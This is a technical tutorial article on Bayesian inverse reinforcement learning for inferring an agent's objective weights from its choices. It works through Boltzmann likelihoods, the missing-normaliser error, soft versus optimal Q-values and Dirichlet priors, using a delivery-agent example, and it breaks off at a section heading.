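# Bayesian inference of objective weights from observed behaviour

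## What is inferred, and an example to follow

Bayesian inference of objective weights uses an agent's observed choices to estimate how much it values each of several goals. The agent may be a driver, an animal or a piece of software. The analyst lists the goals in advance (safety and speed, say), assumes that the agent adds them up with fixed weights, and works out which weights would make the observed choices likely. The result is a probability distribution over possible weights.

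The method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. One of the survey's examples is a self-driving car merging onto a congested freeway. The car could learn from recorded entry-ramp trajectories how a typical driver balances safety against speed, and use this to merge.

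### Decisions, rewards and weights

The usual model of the observed agent is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected discounted total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, so an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

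Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from a policy or, more often, from a limited sample of choices. In the standard setting, the analyst knows the rest of the Markov decision process (MDP).

An agent with several objectives needs a reward with several parts. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define a multi-objective MDP as one whose reward is a vector with one number per objective. The value of a policy is then a vector too, and this creates a difficulty: one policy may do better on safety and another on speed, and the vectors alone do not rank them. A weighted sum does:

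r_w = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_k = 1.

Here r_w is the scalarised reward, w is the objective weight vector, and the weight simplex is the set of all permitted vectors. Each weight is how much one unit of its objective adds to r_w. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) call w the individual's preferences in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for training agents on preference feedback from several teachers, also uses a weighted sum with weights on the simplex.

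The weighted sum limits which preferences can be inferred. Suppose one road is worth 1 unit of safety, another is worth 1 unit of speed, and a third is worth 0.4 of each. Whatever the weights, the better of the first two roads scores at least 0.5 and the third scores 0.4. An agent that wanted a balance of both goals on every trip might well choose the third road, but no weights would make that choice the best one. Hayes and colleagues point out that many human preferences do not fit a linear formula. They give goods traded on an open market as an example that does fit, with prices as the weights.

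Linearity also makes the arithmetic easy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, then a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. The analyst can work out those totals once, then calculate the policy's value under any weights by multiplying and adding.

### A delivery agent at a junction

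A delivery agent comes to a junction and picks one of two roads. Once on a road it stays there. The safe road yields 0.1 units of safety at every step and no speed. The fast road yields 0.1 units of speed at every step and no safety. The discount factor is 0.9, so the total along either road is

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

In the order (safety, speed), the safe road is worth (1, 0) and the fast road is worth (0, 1). The discount gives the same totals as a trip that has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step and so lasts ten steps on average.

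With two objectives there is only one unknown number. Write w for the weight on safety, which leaves 1 − w for speed. The Q-value of the safe road is w and the Q-value of the fast road is 1 − w, so the safe road is better by

w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.

This is positive when w is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. In larger problems, the Q-values are nonlinear in w because the best actions after the first may also depend on the weights. The delivery agent makes no later decisions, so its Q-values are linear in w.

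Over 20 deliveries the agent takes the safe road 15 times and the fast road 5 times. The question is what w must be.

### Why many weights fit the same choices

We start with a simpler agent, which never errs and takes the safe road 20 times out of 20. An observer learns only that w is at least 0.5. At w = 0.51 the agent would give up about one unit of speed for a unit of safety, and at w = 0.99 it would give up 99. With either weight it would always take the safe road at this junction, so the observer could not tell which weight it has even after another thousand deliveries.

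This problem has been known since the field began, and Ng and Russell called it degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal, including the one that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed how much remains undetermined when the agent's policy is optimal for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. For any function that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. In a problem with ten states, ten numbers therefore remain undetermined, even if the analyst knows the policy perfectly.

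Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states. They express the same incentives in different units, and an agent with either one would behave the same way in every environment. Making the weights sum to one deals with the choice of scale, and it also rules out the all-zero reward. (With a fallible agent the scale comes back in another place, as the rationality coefficient β, the number that sets how reliably the agent picks the better action.)

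Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy the agent in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, but they guarantee a policy that performs about as well as the expert's. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes a related, more general point: a policy that shows every optimal action determines the reward up to changes that preserve optimal behaviour, which are exactly the changes that someone computing an optimal policy can tolerate. But the ambiguity does matter to an analyst who wants to know how much speed the agent would trade for safety, because the observed behaviour leaves that undetermined.

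The actual delivery agent took the safe road 15 times and the fast road five times. An agent that never erred would use both roads only if w were exactly 0.5, in which case it would have no preference between them. If the agent sometimes errs, the split fits either a mild preference for safety in a careful agent or a strong preference in a careless one, and we cannot distinguish these from choices at one junction.

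A second junction helps. Its safe road is the same as before, worth (1, 0), but its fast road yields 0.3 units of speed per step and is worth (0, 3). The safe road is now better by

w − 3(1 − w) = 4w − 3,

which is positive only when w is above 0.75.

| | Safe road (safety, speed) | Fast road (safety, speed) | Safe road better by | Weight at which the roads tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2w − 1 | 0.5 |
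| Second junction | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 4w − 3 | 0.75 |

If an agent that never erred took the safe road at the first junction and the fast road at the second, its w would have to lie between 0.5 and 0.75. A third junction with a different trade-off between speed and safety would narrow the range again. Observing a different choice is therefore more informative than observing the same choice again. General results support this. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that behaviour in a single task can never identify the reward, and Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify it up to a constant.

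### From choices to a distribution

When many reward functions fit the observed behaviour, one option is to pick one by a rule, as Ng and Russell did by choosing the reward that best separated the observed policy from its rivals. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead kept all the answers and gave each a probability. They wrote that a typical IRL problem holds "too little information" to yield only one. Their example is a small MDP in which the agent keeps returning to a state s1, from which its preferred action leads back to s1 or on to s2 or s3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This behaviour is reasonable if the reward is at s1, but also if it is at s2 or s3, which the agent reaches through s1.

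For objective weights, their approach comes down to Bayes' rule:

p(w | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | w) × p(w).

On the right, p(w) is the prior, the distribution over weight vectors before observing the behaviour, and p(behaviour | w) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with weights w would have made these choices. The left side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after observing the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst multiplies the two terms on the right for every w and then rescales the results so that the total probability is one.

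Two candidate weights, w = 0.5 and w = 0.8, are enough to illustrate the rule. At w = 0.5 the roads are equally good, so the agent should take each half the time. Suppose that at w = 0.8 it would take the safe road three times in four. The observed sequence of 15 safe and 5 fast choices then has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095, if w = 0.5, and 0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵, or about 0.000013, if w = 0.8. The second figure is 13.7 times the first. If the two weights were equally probable beforehand, w = 0.8 now has a probability of 93%. If the analyst had initially considered w = 0.5 ten times as probable, the same 20 choices would give w = 0.8 a probability of only 58%. The full calculation covers every w between 0 and 1 in the same way.

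Multiplying the 20 probabilities together is valid only if each choice is independent of the others once w is known. Ramachandran and Amir derive this independence from two assumptions about the agent. It is trying to maximise its total reward (so it is not taking the fast road just to find out what is there), and its policy does not change over time.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting the whole distribution. Several reward functions may explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and real demonstrations are limited. Both reasons apply to the delivery agent, since twenty choices are few and even a million at the first junction would fit the careful agent and the careless one equally well. A posterior can represent both kinds of uncertainty if the model allows for them. An analyst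 who fixes β at one value assumes a particular level of carelessness, which makes the posterior narrower.

A single estimate also depends on a prior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert is optimal and the policy fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, report a broader result by Choi and Kim, who showed that most of the non-Bayesian IRL algorithms then in the literature amount to a search for the most probable reward under some prior and some likelihood. Bayesian IRL at least makes those choices explicit, so readers can dispute them.

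### From a reward for every state to a few weights

Both the problem and the use of a prior are older than the 2007 paper. Control theorists had studied essentially the same problem, under the name inverse optimal control, since Kalman's work in 1964, and Stuart Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 1998. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) proposed a prior probability distribution over a person's utility function to decide which questions to ask that person. Ramachandran and Amir brought the prior to IRL and placed it on the reward of each state separately, so an MDP with 1,000 states, the largest in their experiments, has 1,000 unknowns.

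Naming the objectives leaves far fewer values to infer. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 states, but they described the reward with one feature for each of 64 blocks of cells, so they had only 64 weights to find. The delivery problem has one weight. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the Bayesian method to feature weights in this way. It also notes that the demonstrations can be partial or disconnected and that the agent need not be optimal, which are practical advantages for the delivery problem too. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) restated the problem in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* as learning an agent's preferences, which is close to how an analyst of tradeoffs would see it. Recent work keeps the set-up but relaxes some of its assumptions. For example, *Nonparametric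 Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) lets each demonstrated trajectory come from an expert with different weights, and allows negative weights.

Replacing 1,000 state rewards with two weights removes most of the degeneracy, but only because the analyst has assumed that nothing outside the list matters to the agent. If the delivery agent also cares about fuel, and the safe road happens to use less of it, the posterior for the safety weight will wrongly reflect the agent's preference for saving fuel.

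An analyst who wants a posterior over weights has to settle the following:

- Which objectives to include, and in what units. If the analyst measures speed in units half as large, every speed reward doubles and the weights have to change to describe the same agent.
- What the agent's situation was: which actions were open to it, where they led, and how heavily it discounted the future. With a discount factor of 0.8, each road at the first junction would be worth half as much.
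- How Q-values turn into choice probabilities. The usual answer is the Boltzmann likelihood, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of β times its Q-value.
- What prior to place on the weight simplex.
- Whether to fix β, and at what value, or to infer it along with the weights.
- How to compute the posterior. For one unknown weight a fine grid of values will do, while problems with many objectives usually call for random sampling.
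- Which summaries to report, such as an average weight, a range, or the amount of speed the agent would give up for a unit of safety.
- Which checks to run for misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the agent and the way it really chooses.

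## Writing the likelihood of the observed choices

To calculate the likelihood for a candidate w, the analyst has to turn Q-values into choice probabilities. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, which Ramachandran and Amir used, an agent in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q_w(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_w(s, b)).

Here Q_w(s, a) is the Q-value of action a for an agent with weights w. The denominator sums over every action b available in state s, so the probabilities add up to one. An agent with β = 0 picks at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always picking the best action.

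### One choice at the junction

At the first junction the Q-values are w for the safe road and 1 − w for the fast road, so

P(safe) = exp(βw) / (exp(βw) + exp(β(1 − w))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2w − 1))).

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(βw). With β = 5, an agent with w = 0.5 takes the safe road half the time, an agent with w = 0.6 takes it 73% of the time, and an agent with w = 0.8 takes it 95% of the time. (The earlier supposition that an agent with w = 0.8 takes the safe road three times in four corresponds to a β of about 1.8.)

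The probability depends only on the difference between the Q-values. If both roads' Q-values rose by the same amount, the top and bottom of the fraction would grow by the same factor and the probability would stay the same. Bajgar and colleagues note that this holds for the Boltzmann likelihood in general.

For the 20 deliveries, the analyst multiplies 15 factors of P(safe) and five of P(fast). It is easier to add logarithms, which also keeps the computer from rounding a very small product to zero:

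log p(behaviour | w) = 15 log P(safe) + 5 log P(fast).

The likelihood is highest where P(safe) equals the observed share of safe choices, 0.75. That requires β(2w − 1) = log 3, or w = 0.5 + log 3 / (2β), which is 0.61 when β = 5. The same formula predicts that at the second junction, where the safe road is better by 4w − 3, an agent with w = 0.61 and β = 5 would take the safe road about 6% of the time.

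A complete record of behaviour also shows where each action led, so the full likelihood includes the probabilities of those outcomes. The analyst can leave them out because they depend on the environment and not on w. They multiply the likelihood by the same factor for every w, and that factor cancels in the posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir used an exponential because it makes better actions more likely and is easy to reason with. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derived it by assuming that the agent settles for "good enough". Suppose the analyst knows only that the agent's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of all the choice distributions that satisfy this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes the least beyond the margin. A wider margin corresponds to a lower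 β.

The Boltzmann assumption that errors become rarer as the difference in value grows is a reasonable default, but the estimate of 0.61 depends on it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists several other models of the agent, including one in which it behaves rationally apart from occasional deviations. Suppose the delivery agent erred on a quarter of its trips, regardless of how much the options differed in value. The 15 safe choices and five fast ones would then be equally probable for every w above 0.5, so they would show which objective counts for more, but not by how much.

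### Whole trajectories and pairwise comparisons

Sometimes the analyst observes a whole course of action rather than separate decisions. Write ξ for a trajectory and Φ(ξ) for the vector of its totals, one per objective. The Boltzmann likelihood for a trajectory is

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)),

where w·Φ(ξ) is the weighted sum of the totals and the sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory the agent could have produced.

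This version suits someone who plans a complete motion and can carry it out, such as a person guiding a robot arm across a table. It does not suit environments where chance plays a large part. Suppose a road is jammed on half of all days. The formula treats the jammed trip and the clear trip as two options and makes the clear one more probable because its reward is higher, even though the agent could not choose between them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore restricts the plain exponential form to deterministic environments, and for stochastic ones gives a formula that accounts for the environment's randomness. The state-action version is better when outcomes are uncertain or when the analyst has only scattered decisions.

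The other common case is a comparison, where someone sees two trajectories and picks the one they prefer. The sum then has only two terms:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It fits answers to explicit questions, and it is easy to compute.

Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence, a choice from a set of options. The analyst knows the options in a comparison, having supplied them, but has to assume them in a demonstration and may get them wrong. If the fast road had been closed on eight of the 15 days when the delivery agent took the safe road, those eight trips would not have been choices. The true count would be seven safe trips to five fast ones, and with β = 5 the most likely w would fall from 0.61 to 0.53.

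At the first junction all three versions give the same formula, since there are only two roads and each is a single trajectory. In larger problems they need different amounts of computation. The state-action version sums over perhaps four actions, while a sum over whole trajectories would have about a trillion terms for an agent that takes one of four actions at each of 20 steps. With continuous motions the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, compared two common approximations and found that averaging over randomly sampled trajectories worked better when β was low, and using only the best trajectory worked better when β was high.

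Hoegerman and Losey also tested whether repeated inputs are independent, as multiplying their probabilities assumes. Ten people physically corrected a robot arm's motion several times in a row. The estimates were more accurate when the model allowed each correction to depend on the ones before it, apparently because people were often fixing mistakes in their previous correction.

### Why the sum over actions has to stay

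A Bayesian calculation contains two normalising terms that are easy to confuse. One is the overall probability of the behaviour, averaged over all weights, which is the same for every w and so cancels when the analyst compares two candidates. The other is the sum over actions inside the likelihood, which does not cancel because its Q-values depend on w.

Ramachandran and Amir start with a separate normalising term for each observed choice. They then combine these into a single 1/Z, call Z "the appropriate normalizing constant", and absorb it into the constant of the posterior. They say that this constant is hard to compute but that their sampler doesn't need it, because it uses only ratios of densities. But Z varies with the reward function, so it doesn't cancel in those ratios. In proving that their sampler, PolicyWalk, converges quickly, they explicitly drop the constant and use only the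 sum of the Q-values. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, who keep the sum over actions in their own model, call the resulting form an ad hoc choice and "probably the weakest point in this approach".

The delivery agent shows how much damage this does. Without the sum, each safe choice contributes βw to the log-likelihood and each fast choice contributes β(1 − w). The total is

15βw + 5β(1 − w) = β(5 + 10w).

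This rises steadily with w, so it peaks at w = 1 whatever the value of β. The correct log-likelihood subtracts 20 times the logarithm of the sum over actions. With β = 5 the figures are:

| w | P(safe) | Log-likelihood without the sum | Amount subtracted | Correct log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 63.9 | −13.9 |
| 0.61 | 0.75 | 55.5 | 66.7 | −11.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 65.0 | 81.0 | −16.0 |
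| 1 | 0.99 | 75.0 | 100.1 | −25.1 |

In the correct version, the observed choices are about a million times as probable at w = 0.61 as at w = 1. The version without the sum instead favours w = 1 by a factor of about 300 million. With a uniform prior on w, it gives a posterior with 95% of its probability above w = 0.94. An agent with w = 0.94 would take the fast road about once in 80 trips, but this one took it five times in 20. This version's peak also does not depend on the strength of the evidence, and would still be at w = 1 if only 11 of the 20 choices had been safe.

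The error can also favour the objective that the agent chose less often. Suppose every delivery begins with a stretch of open road worth one unit of speed, whichever road the agent takes afterwards. This cannot affect the choice, so the correct likelihood does not change. Without the sum, the log-likelihood becomes β(25 − 10w), which peaks at w = 0, so the same 15 safe choices and five fast ones would indicate an agent that cares only about speed.

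The shortened formula fails because it favours any weights that make the agent's situation look good, regardless of what else the agent could have done. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the normaliser as a form of calibration, because with it a reward function does not become more likely just by giving every trajectory a higher reward. Hoegerman and Losey give the example of a robot that has to learn whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically. Every angle scores between −12.9 and −5 under their reward for "horizontal", and between −1.6 and 0 under their reward for "vertical". A robot that ignores the normaliser concludes "vertical" even when the person holds the cup perfectly horizontal, because that angle scores −1.6 under the "vertical" reward and only −5 under the "horizontal" one.

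They also prove that it is safe to ignore the normaliser when it has the same value for every candidate reward. For linear rewards with weight vectors of length one, this requires the trajectories' feature totals to form a sphere centred on zero, which will rarely happen in practice. In their simulations, robots inferred the tradeoff between two features (such as how far to push a box and how far to travel) from three demonstrations by each of 100 simulated people. Ignoring the normaliser gave the largest error in all three tasks at both levels of β.

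Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. On random MDPs and mazes, their sampler with the sum found better policies than the demonstrator's, while their implementation of Ramachandran and Amir's method, without the sum, on average did not. But the two methods also used different priors, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attributed the difference in results to the prior.

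Readers can't always tell from the literature which version a method used. Hoegerman and Losey list *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) among the methods that do not explicitly account for the normaliser, but that paper's likelihood includes the full sum over actions. An analyst who reuses someone's code can check for the sum by adding the same number to the Q-values of all actions in one state. If the log-likelihood changes, the sum is missing.

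### Why the mistake always leads to a corner

The false peak at w = 1 in the delivery problem is an example of a general result. Without the sum, the log-likelihood always has a maximum at a corner of the weight simplex, where one objective has all the weight. This happens because optimal Q-values are convex in w, meaning that if we plot one against w, the straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below the curve.

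A third road makes this easier to see. Suppose a ring road leaves the junction and forks at once. One branch is worth (0.8, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.8). An agent with weight w on safety will take whichever branch suits it better, so the Q-value of the ring road is

max(0.8w + 0.1(1 − w), 0.1w + 0.8(1 − w)) = max(0.1 + 0.7w, 0.8 − 0.7w).

This is 0.8 at w = 0, falls to 0.45 at w = 0.5, and returns to 0.8 at w = 1. The general proof has four steps.

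1. Fix an action and a policy π to follow afterwards. The expected totals form a vector q^π, and their value w·q^π is linear in w.
2. The optimal Q-value is the largest of these over all policies. Take two weight vectors u and v and a mixture λu + (1 − λ)v, with λ between 0 and 1. The policy that is best for the mixture has the value λ(u·q^π) + (1 − λ)(v·q^π). Here u·q^π cannot exceed the optimal Q-value at u, and v·q^π cannot exceed the one at v. So the optimal Q-value at the mixture is at most λ times the one at u plus (1 − λ) times the one at v, which is the definition of convexity.
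3. The log-likelihood without the sum is β times a total of optimal Q-values, and a total of convex functions is convex. Call it F.
4. Every w on the simplex is a weighted average of the corners e₁, …, e_k, with the weights w₁, …, w_k themselves. By convexity F(w) ≤ w₁F(e₁) + … + w_kF(e_k), and this average cannot be larger than the largest F(eᵢ).

So no point on the simplex has a higher likelihood than the best corner, for any environment, any positive β and any set of observed choices. An analyst who drops the sum and reports the most likely weights will find, apart from ties, that the agent cares about only one objective. A prior that gives little probability to the corners can move the posterior's peak inward, but the likelihood still wrongly pulls it toward a corner.

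The convexity is a standard result. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves it differently for optimal state values, by showing that each round of value iteration (the usual algorithm for computing optimal values) preserves the inequality. Ramachandran and Amir's convergence proof uses part of the argument, namely that the total for any fixed policy is linear in the rewards and never exceeds the total for the optimal one.

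For the two original roads, the log-likelihood is concave, so it has a single peak. When later decisions matter, it can have more than one peak. Suppose an agent keeps choosing the ring road over a road worth (0.5, 0.5). The agent might care mostly about safety or mostly about speed, so the likelihood is high when the weight on safety is near either end of its range and low in the middle. The posterior should reflect this ambiguity in the evidence.

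### Getting Q-values for any weights

Evaluating the likelihood at a candidate w requires the optimal Q-values for that w. The direct method is to build the scalarised reward and solve the Markov decision process again, which Bayesian IRL may have to do thousands of times, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues point out. Their method proposes candidate Q-values and derives the rewards from them, which takes far less computation. This works well when every state has its own unknown reward. With a few named objectives, most sets of Q-values don't correspond to any weight vector, and there is a simpler shortcut.

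Step 2 of the proof shows that the optimal Q-value is the maximum of the dot products between w and a set of vectors that do not depend on w, so the analyst can compute the vectors once and store them. For the ring road, the vectors are (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). At w = (0.6, 0.4), the dot products are 0.52 and 0.38, so the Q-value is 0.52. Computing the Q-value for another w takes two more dot products and no further planning.

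Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, gave an algorithm that finds all the vectors needed. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state and action, and repeatedly replaces it with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Their version keeps a set of vectors instead. Each update pools the sets for the next actions, keeps only the vectors that are best for some w, discounts them and adds the immediate reward vector. Where chance affects the next state, it also averages over the possibilities. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call a set of policies that includes a best one for every w a convex coverage set. Plotted against w, the best value in the set forms connected straight segments that bend upwards, like the V of the ring road.

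Barrett and Narayanan illustrate the pruning with a guinea pig in a maze that has four stashes of food, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) in units of hay and carrot. No weights make the fourth stash the best, so a planner can ignore it. But a Boltzmann agent sometimes picks an inferior action, so if all four stashes are available when the animal chooses, the likelihood's normalising sum must include all four. Pruning is safe only for what happens after the action, where the Q-value assumes optimal behaviour. The algorithm stores a separate set for each state and action, so it provides the values needed to compute the likelihood.

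The number of vectors depends on the problem. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some w, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of objectives, though Barrett and Narayanan expect it to be manageable for five or fewer. Their test has three objectives, gathering each of two resources and avoiding enemies, and only six policies are ever optimal. If the full set is too large, the analyst can store vectors for a selection of good policies. Because the maximum is then taken over fewer policies, the Q-values will be too low wherever the selection lacks the best one.

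### Optimal and soft Q-values

The Boltzmann likelihood with optimal Q-values describes an odd sort of agent. It makes mistakes now, but it values each action as if it would never make another. The main alternative uses soft Q-values, which assume that the agent will go on choosing in the same random way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the calculation is ordinary value iteration with one change. The value of a state is no longer the largest Q-value there but a smoothed maximum, which with β included is

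V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)).

The soft maximum is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most log(number of actions)/β, so the difference is small for a reliable agent (high β) and large for a careless one (low β).

Soft Q-values have two standard justifications, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that they give the same choice rule. In one, the agent maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus for keeping its choices varied. In the other, which comes from economics, the agent chooses optimally but also responds to random factors, drawn separately for each option, that the analyst cannot see.

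Both the soft model and the whole-trajectory model make actions that lead to more options more attractive. For example, an agent with w = 0.5 and β = 5 can choose between the safe road, the fast road and the ring road, which later forks into two branches. The safe and fast roads are worth 0.5 each. The ring road's optimal Q-value is 0.45, so an agent that chooses by optimal Q-values takes it 28% of the time. Its soft Q-value is 0.45 + log 2 / 5, or about 0.59 (without discounting before the fork), so an agent that chooses by soft Q-values takes it 44% of the time. The whole-trajectory formula also gives 44%, because it counts the two branches as separate options. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the soft model and the whole-trajectory model are identical whenever the environment is deterministic.

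Using soft Q-values instead of optimal ones can change the inferred weights. If the fast road split into two identical lanes, the optimal Q-values at the first junction would not change, and 15 safe choices out of 20 would still give an estimate of w = 0.61. With soft Q-values, the extra lane makes the fast road more attractive, so the agent must care more about safety to avoid it as often, and the estimate rises to 0.68. The higher estimate is sensible if each lane has its own unseen advantages, such as being clear on a day when the other is blocked. If the lanes are interchangeable, the second should make no difference, so the estimate from optimal Q-values is more believable.

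Published work uses both optimal and soft Q-values, sometimes under the same name. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reserves "Boltzmann-rational" for the version with optimal Q-values. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* describes its likelihood as Ramachandran and Amir's, but computes the Q-values by soft value iteration. Anyone comparing weights from two papers should check which Q-values each one used.

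Soft Q-values also take more computation, because the analyst must rerun soft value iteration for each candidate w. Storing a few vectors is not enough, since a soft value is not the maximum of a finite list of dot products. Soft Q-values are still convex in w, so leaving out the sum over actions would push the estimate to a corner here too. For the delivery agent's two original roads, the soft and optimal Q-values are equal because the agent makes no decisions after the junction.

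## Choosing a prior over weights

Bayes' rule also needs a prior p(w). On the weight simplex the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

p(w) = w₁^(α₁ − 1) × w₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × w_k^(α_k − 1) / B(α).

The analyst picks the positive numbers α₁, …, α_k, and the constant B(α) makes the total probability one. The prior average of wᵢ is αᵢ divided by the sum of the α's. An analyst who expects safety to count twice as much as speed could set the α's to (2, 1), or to (20, 10) if more confident.

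Giving every objective the same α treats the objectives alike, and the value then sets the shape. If it is one, every exponent is zero and the density is uniform. Below one, the density climbs towards the edges of the simplex, which favours agents with a single dominant objective. Above one, it falls to zero at the edges and favours balance. For the delivery agent, with β = 5:

| α for both objectives | Prior probability that w is between 0.25 and 0.75 | Average w after the 20 deliveries |
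|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.61 |

The prior hardly matters here, because β is fixed and the choices give direct evidence about the only unknown. It matters much more when the choices can't determine every weight. Suppose the agent might also care about fuel, and both roads use the same amount. The 20 deliveries then determine only the difference between the safety and speed weights, which is about 0.22. The fuel weight could be anything from 0 to 0.78, and only the prior makes some values in that range more probable than others. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for pairwise comparisons in *The Missing Coefficients*. If a change in the weights leaves the score difference of every compared pair the same, the likelihood provides no direct information about that change, however many comparisons there are.

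### Uniform is not neutral with many objectives

Under a uniform prior on k objectives, the chance that a given weight exceeds 0.5 is (1/2)^(k − 1). This is because the region of the simplex where that weight exceeds 0.5 is a half-scale copy of the whole simplex, which has k − 1 dimensions. With two objectives, the chance is one half. With ten, it is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002, and the chance that any of the ten has more than half the weight is about 2%. An analyst who uses this prior with ten objectives therefore assumes that the agent almost certainly spreads its concern widely, even if they chose the prior to avoid making assumptions.

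A Dirichlet prior with a small α tends to concentrate the weight on a few criteria. In *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems*, Mohammadi (2022) sets every α to 1/n for n criteria to limit the prior's influence, citing the maximum entropy principle. With ten criteria, though, that prior gives a 77% chance that one of them has more than half the weight. The maximum-entropy distribution on the simplex is also the uniform one, which sets every α to 1 instead of 1/n.

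The prior also depends on how the analyst divides up the objectives. Suppose an analyst starts with two objectives, speed and safety, then splits safety into nine parts (pedestrians, cyclists, parked cars and so on). Under a uniform prior, the average weight on speed drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance that speed outweighs all of safety drops from 0.5 to 0.002, although nothing about the agent has changed. Setting α to 1/9 for each part of safety and 1 for speed fixes this, because the total weight on safety is then uniform between 0 and 1 again.

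Shen and colleagues met this problem when inferring a user's weights from choices between pairs of generated texts or captions. They use the weights to combine specialised models. For summaries of radiology reports, they use 29 quality measures, ten of which measure similarity to a reference text. In a pilot with only two simulated users and an earlier set of models, a uniform prior gave estimates closer to equal weights and worse predictions of held-out choices. For the main experiments, they grouped measures that rise and fall together, calculated how spread out the weights would be if each group were divided at random, and chose the α that gave the same spread. That α was about 0.2 for the 29 measures, 0.25 for 21 measures of image captions and 0.99 for 16 measures of stories. At 0.2, the prior standard deviation of a weight is 0.070, about twice its value under a uniform prior.

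With so many weights and few choices, the posterior depends mostly on the prior. In simulations that drew users from the assumed prior and model, Shen and colleagues found that their 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But intervals computed from the prior alone were about as wide and as accurate. Such coverage is evidence that the intervals are reliable for real users only if those users resemble draws from the prior.

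An analyst who knows more about some objectives than others can give their weights different priors. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which covers robots that learn by asking people to compare trajectories, uses a prior that is flat for the uncertain weights and tight for the rest. The robot then picks the questions expected to be most informative, which are about the uncertain weights.

### A change of units changes the prior

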